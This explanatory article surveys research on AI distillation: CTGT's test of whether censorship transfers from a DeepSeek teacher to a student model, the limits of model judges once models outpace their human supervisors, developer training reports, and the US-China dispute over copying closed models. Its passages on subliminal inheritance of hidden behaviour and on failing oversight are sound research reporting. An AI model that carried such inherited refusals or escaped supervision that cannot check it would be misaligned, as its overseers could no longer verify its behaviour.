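The company CTGT tested whether a student model would inherit censorship from a Chinese teacher model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported the theory that this might happen through a kind of subliminal learning. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) paired each question on a topic sensitive in China with a similar question about another country. One pair covers the famine during the Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four judge models scored every response for censorship from 0 to 100.

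The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45.5 points higher on the sensitive questions than on their twins across 76 political pairs. The American model GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.4 points before training on DeepSeek's responses and −1.4 points afterward. The test would probably have detected a transfer of even a quarter of the teacher's gap, so it is good evidence that this student didn't acquire much censorship.

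The CTGT result is weak evidence about distillation in general, because the conditions made DeepSeek's political refusals unlikely to transfer. The training data covered only financial reasoning, so the student had no political refusals to imitate. The teacher and student also came from different base models, which usually makes subliminal learning much weaker. A version of GPT-OSS trained on its own corrected responses did as well at finance as the student, so the student may not have needed much from DeepSeek. CTGT also has an interest in the result, because it promotes the finance models that came out of the project.

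DeepSeek-AI's own students had more opportunity to learn censorship because their demonstrations covered general tasks as well as reasoning. *R1dacted* (2025) tested all six students on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. It quotes a refusal in which one student calls itself DeepSeek-R1 and refers the user to official documents. Ordinary imitation of similar responses in the training data could easily explain this. A stronger test than CTGT's would train the student on general conversations, with and without the political ones, and use a teacher built on the student's own base model.

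### When no expert can check

A written principle can replace thousands of human demonstrations, but someone still has to check that the model judging responses applies it correctly. Bai and colleagues tested their models as judges on 438 pairs of responses where people had already chosen the better one. Nobody can build such a test for questions that no expert can settle. In their survey of self-improvement, Yang and colleagues make the similar point that feedback may stop being informative once a model matches the people who supervise it.

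Model-generated demonstrations are limited by people's ability to recognise a good response rather than to write one. This is often an improvement, because many people can judge a legal summary or a medical explanation that they couldn't have written. But raters who lack expertise or time can easily misjudge responses, as the crowdworkers who preferred ChatGPT's imitators did. Bai and colleagues wanted models to take over more of the supervision, but only if the supervising model became more capable along with the model it supervised and kept the intended goals.

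A judge that is reliable on easier questions may be less reliable on harder ones. Good responses are rarer on harder questions, so even if the judge stays equally accurate, a larger share of the responses it accepts will be bad. Its accuracy will probably fall too.

Some difficult tasks have parts that a tool can check. Tayal and colleagues describe critics that use search results or the output of a program. These critics can catch a false citation or a calculation error in an otherwise unverifiable report, but they can't show that the report's recommendation is wise.

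Another option is to train where checking is possible and hope the skill carries over. In the puzzle experiment, training with an answer key for puzzles with two or three people raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people from 10% to 21%. Adding a second training stage with a key for puzzles with four or five people raised it to 28%. Checks on easier problems can help with harder ones, but Qi and colleagues could measure the improvement only because they also had an answer key for the hardest puzzles.

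## Reports from developers and the dispute over copying closed models

Companies often release a model with a technical report on how they trained it. These reports cover larger models and datasets than most academic experiments, and they show which methods developers consider worth paying for. They are weaker evidence about why a model improved, because few developers retrain a model at this scale without one stage of training to measure what that stage added. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip company NVIDIA gave a 49-billion-parameter model only one pass through its demonstrations because it lacked the time and computing power for more, although smaller trials had suggested that three or four passes would work better.

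Developers also choose what to publish. NVIDIA tried rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same model, found no gain and left it out. The report gives no figures for this, so readers can't tell whether the method failed or the trial was too small. The company also picked checkpoints partly by their scores on some of the benchmarks it reports, which probably makes those scores a little too high.

### A student that passed its teacher

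NVIDIA's largest model in the series, LN-Ultra, has 253 billion parameters and is a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its training set included about 3.9 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, several times as many as DeepSeek-AI used for its own students. NVIDIA then trained the model with reinforcement learning, mainly on science questions. The table shows LN-Ultra's scores after each stage.

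| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 66.4% | 76.0% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.4% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 60.6% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2% | 88.9% | 88.8% |

After imitation, LN-Ultra was behind its teacher, R1, on all six tests. After reinforcement learning it led on five, but most of the leads were tiny, amounting to less than one problem on each AIME contest. The exception was GPQA Diamond, a science test, where it led by about nine of the 198 questions. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning had concentrated on science. On Arena Hard, which estimates how much people would like a model's answers, LN-Ultra scored 87.0 and R1 scored 92.0.

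Bercovich and colleagues conclude that distillation inherently limits a student and that reinforcement learning is essential for surpassing the teacher. The table shows only that this student didn't surpass R1 by imitation and did after reinforcement learning. In theory, a student can surpass its teacher if a filter removes the teacher's mistakes. NVIDIA did filter, drawing 16 solutions from R1 for each mathematics problem and keeping those that reached the expected answer. Imitating the filtered solutions wasn't enough here, but more imitation might have been. In NVIDIA's own trials, programming scores were still rising when the number of demonstrations reached 736,000, up from 25,000. That result also limits how far one can generalise from s1, which gained little in mathematics from going beyond 1,000 examples.

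The scores after imitation may not be the best that imitation achieved, either. NVIDIA had checkpoints with higher scores but began reinforcement learning from an earlier one, because more imitation made reinforcement learning less likely to succeed. The final model also went through two more short stages of reinforcement learning, for following instructions and for general helpfulness, so its scores can't be attributed to the science training alone.

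Students of the same size can match the same teacher to different degrees. NVIDIA and DeepSeek-AI both trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on R1's traces. After imitation alone, NVIDIA's, a smaller model in the series, scored 62.5% on the 2024 AIME and 53.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 50.4% and 49.0% for DeepSeek-AI's. The difference must come from the data and the training. NVIDIA found, for instance, that adding more chemistry questions raised the GPQA score.

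The reinforcement learning for LN-Ultra took about 140,000 GPU hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek-AI reports for the whole R1 project. NVIDIA didn't use this kind of training on its smaller models because early trials supported DeepSeek-AI's finding that distillation works better for models of that size.

### Alternating imitation with reinforcement learning

Some developers go back to imitation after reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a loop for an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and video:

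1. The model trains on reasoning traces, many of them from other models and some with corrections by people.
2. Reinforcement learning improves it.
3. The improved model answers the questions in the first training set again. A reward model, which is another model trained to score responses, compares each new response with the existing one, and the better of the two stays.
4. A new model trains on the updated set and begins the next stage of reinforcement learning, on problems that it solves sometimes but not always.

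Kuaishou tested this on an earlier version of the model. Reinforcement learning alone gave an average of 60.37 on its mathematics benchmarks. A round of rejection sampling and retraining, followed by a second phase of reinforcement learning, gave 62.24. The company credits the rejection sampling for the gain, but the second model also had more reinforcement learning. A fair test would also give the first model a second phase of reinforcement learning, without the new demonstrations in between.

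A separate comparison better isolates the effect of the demonstrations. Before any further reinforcement learning, training on the updated set raised the average on eight general benchmarks from 75.32 to 76.33. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, MM-Vet, and two of the eight scores fell slightly. The new demonstrations therefore probably helped a little, and the reinforcement learning that followed added about three more points.

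Kuaishou also revived the idea behind STaR's hints. Without hints, the model failed all four attempts on 25.6% of about 8,000 problems. A hint that only named the relevant concept reduced this to 13.4%, and a complete solution reduced it to 0.2%. Kuaishou gives the model the weakest hint that leads to a correct response, then trains it on that response. This raised the general average modestly, from 79.41 to 80.13.

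Tencent used a similar sequence in 2026 for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*. It first trained a strong reasoner with reinforcement learning, then had that model write four responses to each question in a large set. Tencent kept the responses that reached the right answer and satisfied a critic, and favoured questions on which the remaining responses agreed. Like STaR, it then returned to the pretrained model, training it on the resulting million or so demonstrations along with ordinary question-and-answer data. Tencent reasoned that continuing from the reinforcement-learned model would preserve that model's narrow range of responses. It then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

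The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, against 57.2 for its small predecessor and 61.2 for a similar Qwen model. These figures don't measure what the loop contributed, because Tencent had also changed the underlying language model and added training data. Tencent ran the loop only once and judged that sufficient. Favoring questions with consistent answers also tends to select easier ones, the imbalance that Zhong and colleagues blamed for the plateau in self-training.

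### From large models to small ones

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains a more controlled comparison. Alibaba trained its largest models with a long sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilled them into the smaller ones. The small models first imitated the large models' responses and then went through on-policy distillation. To test the second step, Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the first step and continued training it in two ways.

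| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 90.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with about a tenth of the GPU hours, though that figure excludes the computation used for the teacher. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, attributes this kind of efficiency to dense supervision, in which the student gets a score for every token.

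The column for 64 attempts fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning makes successes more frequent, while a teacher can extend coverage. But the difference between 90.0% and 93.3% is one problem. The student also still scored below its possible teachers. The weaker one, Qwen3-32B, scored 81.4% on the same contest.

### Several specialists, one student

A developer can also train a separate specialist model for each subject and then combine them. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used reinforcement learning to train specialists from one base model, had each generate demonstrations in its own subject, and trained a single model on all the demonstrations. The company reported that this model scored slightly below the specialists and that more reinforcement learning closed the gap. For *MiMo-V2-Flash* (2026), Xiaomi instead used on-policy distillation, in which specialists in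 different subjects scored one student model's responses token by token.

In these pipelines the developer controls the limit on the teacher's ability and can raise it with more reinforcement learning. The specialists' skills ultimately depend on the verifiers used to train them.

Tencent merged the parameters of its two specialist models into one model, without using demonstrations. One specialist had trained on tasks with graded scores, such as pointing at an object, and the other on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, such as multiple choice. Tencent merged them because training a single model on both kinds of task had made it less precise on the graded ones, since right-or-wrong tasks reward longer reasoning.

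Kuaishou evaluated such a merger on five tests of reading text in images. Its general model averaged 78.3%, a specialist 83.7%, and the merger of the two 84.5%. Nearly all of the merged model's lead over the specialist came from one test. Training the specialist for longer kept improving it at its own task, but beyond a certain point made the merged model worse.

### The dispute over American models

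The developers in these examples used their own models as teachers or, like NVIDIA, a model whose weights are public. The political dispute is about distilling models whose owners object to it. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output for training competitors.

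Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026). It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used plans by GPT-4o to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

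These documents show that Chinese developers have trained on American models' output, and some of those developers have openly described doing so. The documents provide much less evidence about China's best models, because the published examples are small or narrow. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by the companies they copy.

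Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters. In talks with US officials in July, before the public accusation, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official. DeepSeek-AI's R1 report had described indirect exposure to OpenAI models through web pages.

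### What a closed teacher passes on

Leading American companies don't show users their models' full reasoning, and how much this limits a student model matters to the dispute. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that students learned more from exact reasoning traces than from summaries in tests on coding and defensive security tasks for OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026).

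Students can still learn a good deal without the traces. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the actions a larger Qwen model took to complete tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The student's success rate rose from 7% to 18% with the actions alone and to 35% when the training data also included short summaries of the teacher's reasoning. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, training on visible output and summaries raised the student's success rate from 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

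The two results are compatible. Adding summaries nearly doubled the student's success compared with actions alone, so information about the reasoning clearly helps, and exact traces may help more. But a small student can learn a lot from the closed-model output that any customer sees. This student started from a very low level, and a company whose model is already close to the teacher would presumably gain less.

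### How much copying explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

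The fullest case for a large effect is *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), in which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for US action. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert estimated these at 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 35 to 93 times the size of the demonstration set that DeepSeek-AI described for R1. CNAS also argues that competitive companies would be unlikely to go to such trouble without some benefit, and that China has few firms selling expert-written data, so its developers need another source.

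This makes it likely that the companies benefited, but volume is a poor measure of how much they did. A developer may discard most of what it collects, and s1 did well with only 1,000 examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student's abilities depend partly on the number of responses and partly on the computing power available to train it.

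Experiments also support the other view. DeepSeek-AI got large improvements from reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces, and student models of the same teacher perform at very different levels. These results don't rule out a large contribution from American models at other stages, such as grading responses or cleaning data.

CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can measure the effect directly. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Copying could produce that pattern if science and programming skills transfer more easily, but so could a decision to devote scarce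 computing power to skills that customers want. Open weights make the effect even harder to isolate, because a company that never used an American model may have learned from a Chinese model that did.

The public evidence is therefore too weak to support the words "main reason". A narrowing gap is also poor evidence of whether the teacher's ability limits the student's, because a student that only imitates can catch up quickly while it is far behind. LN-Ultra, an American student model with a Chinese teacher, did pass its teacher on science questions, but this took far more computing power than most developers can spare.
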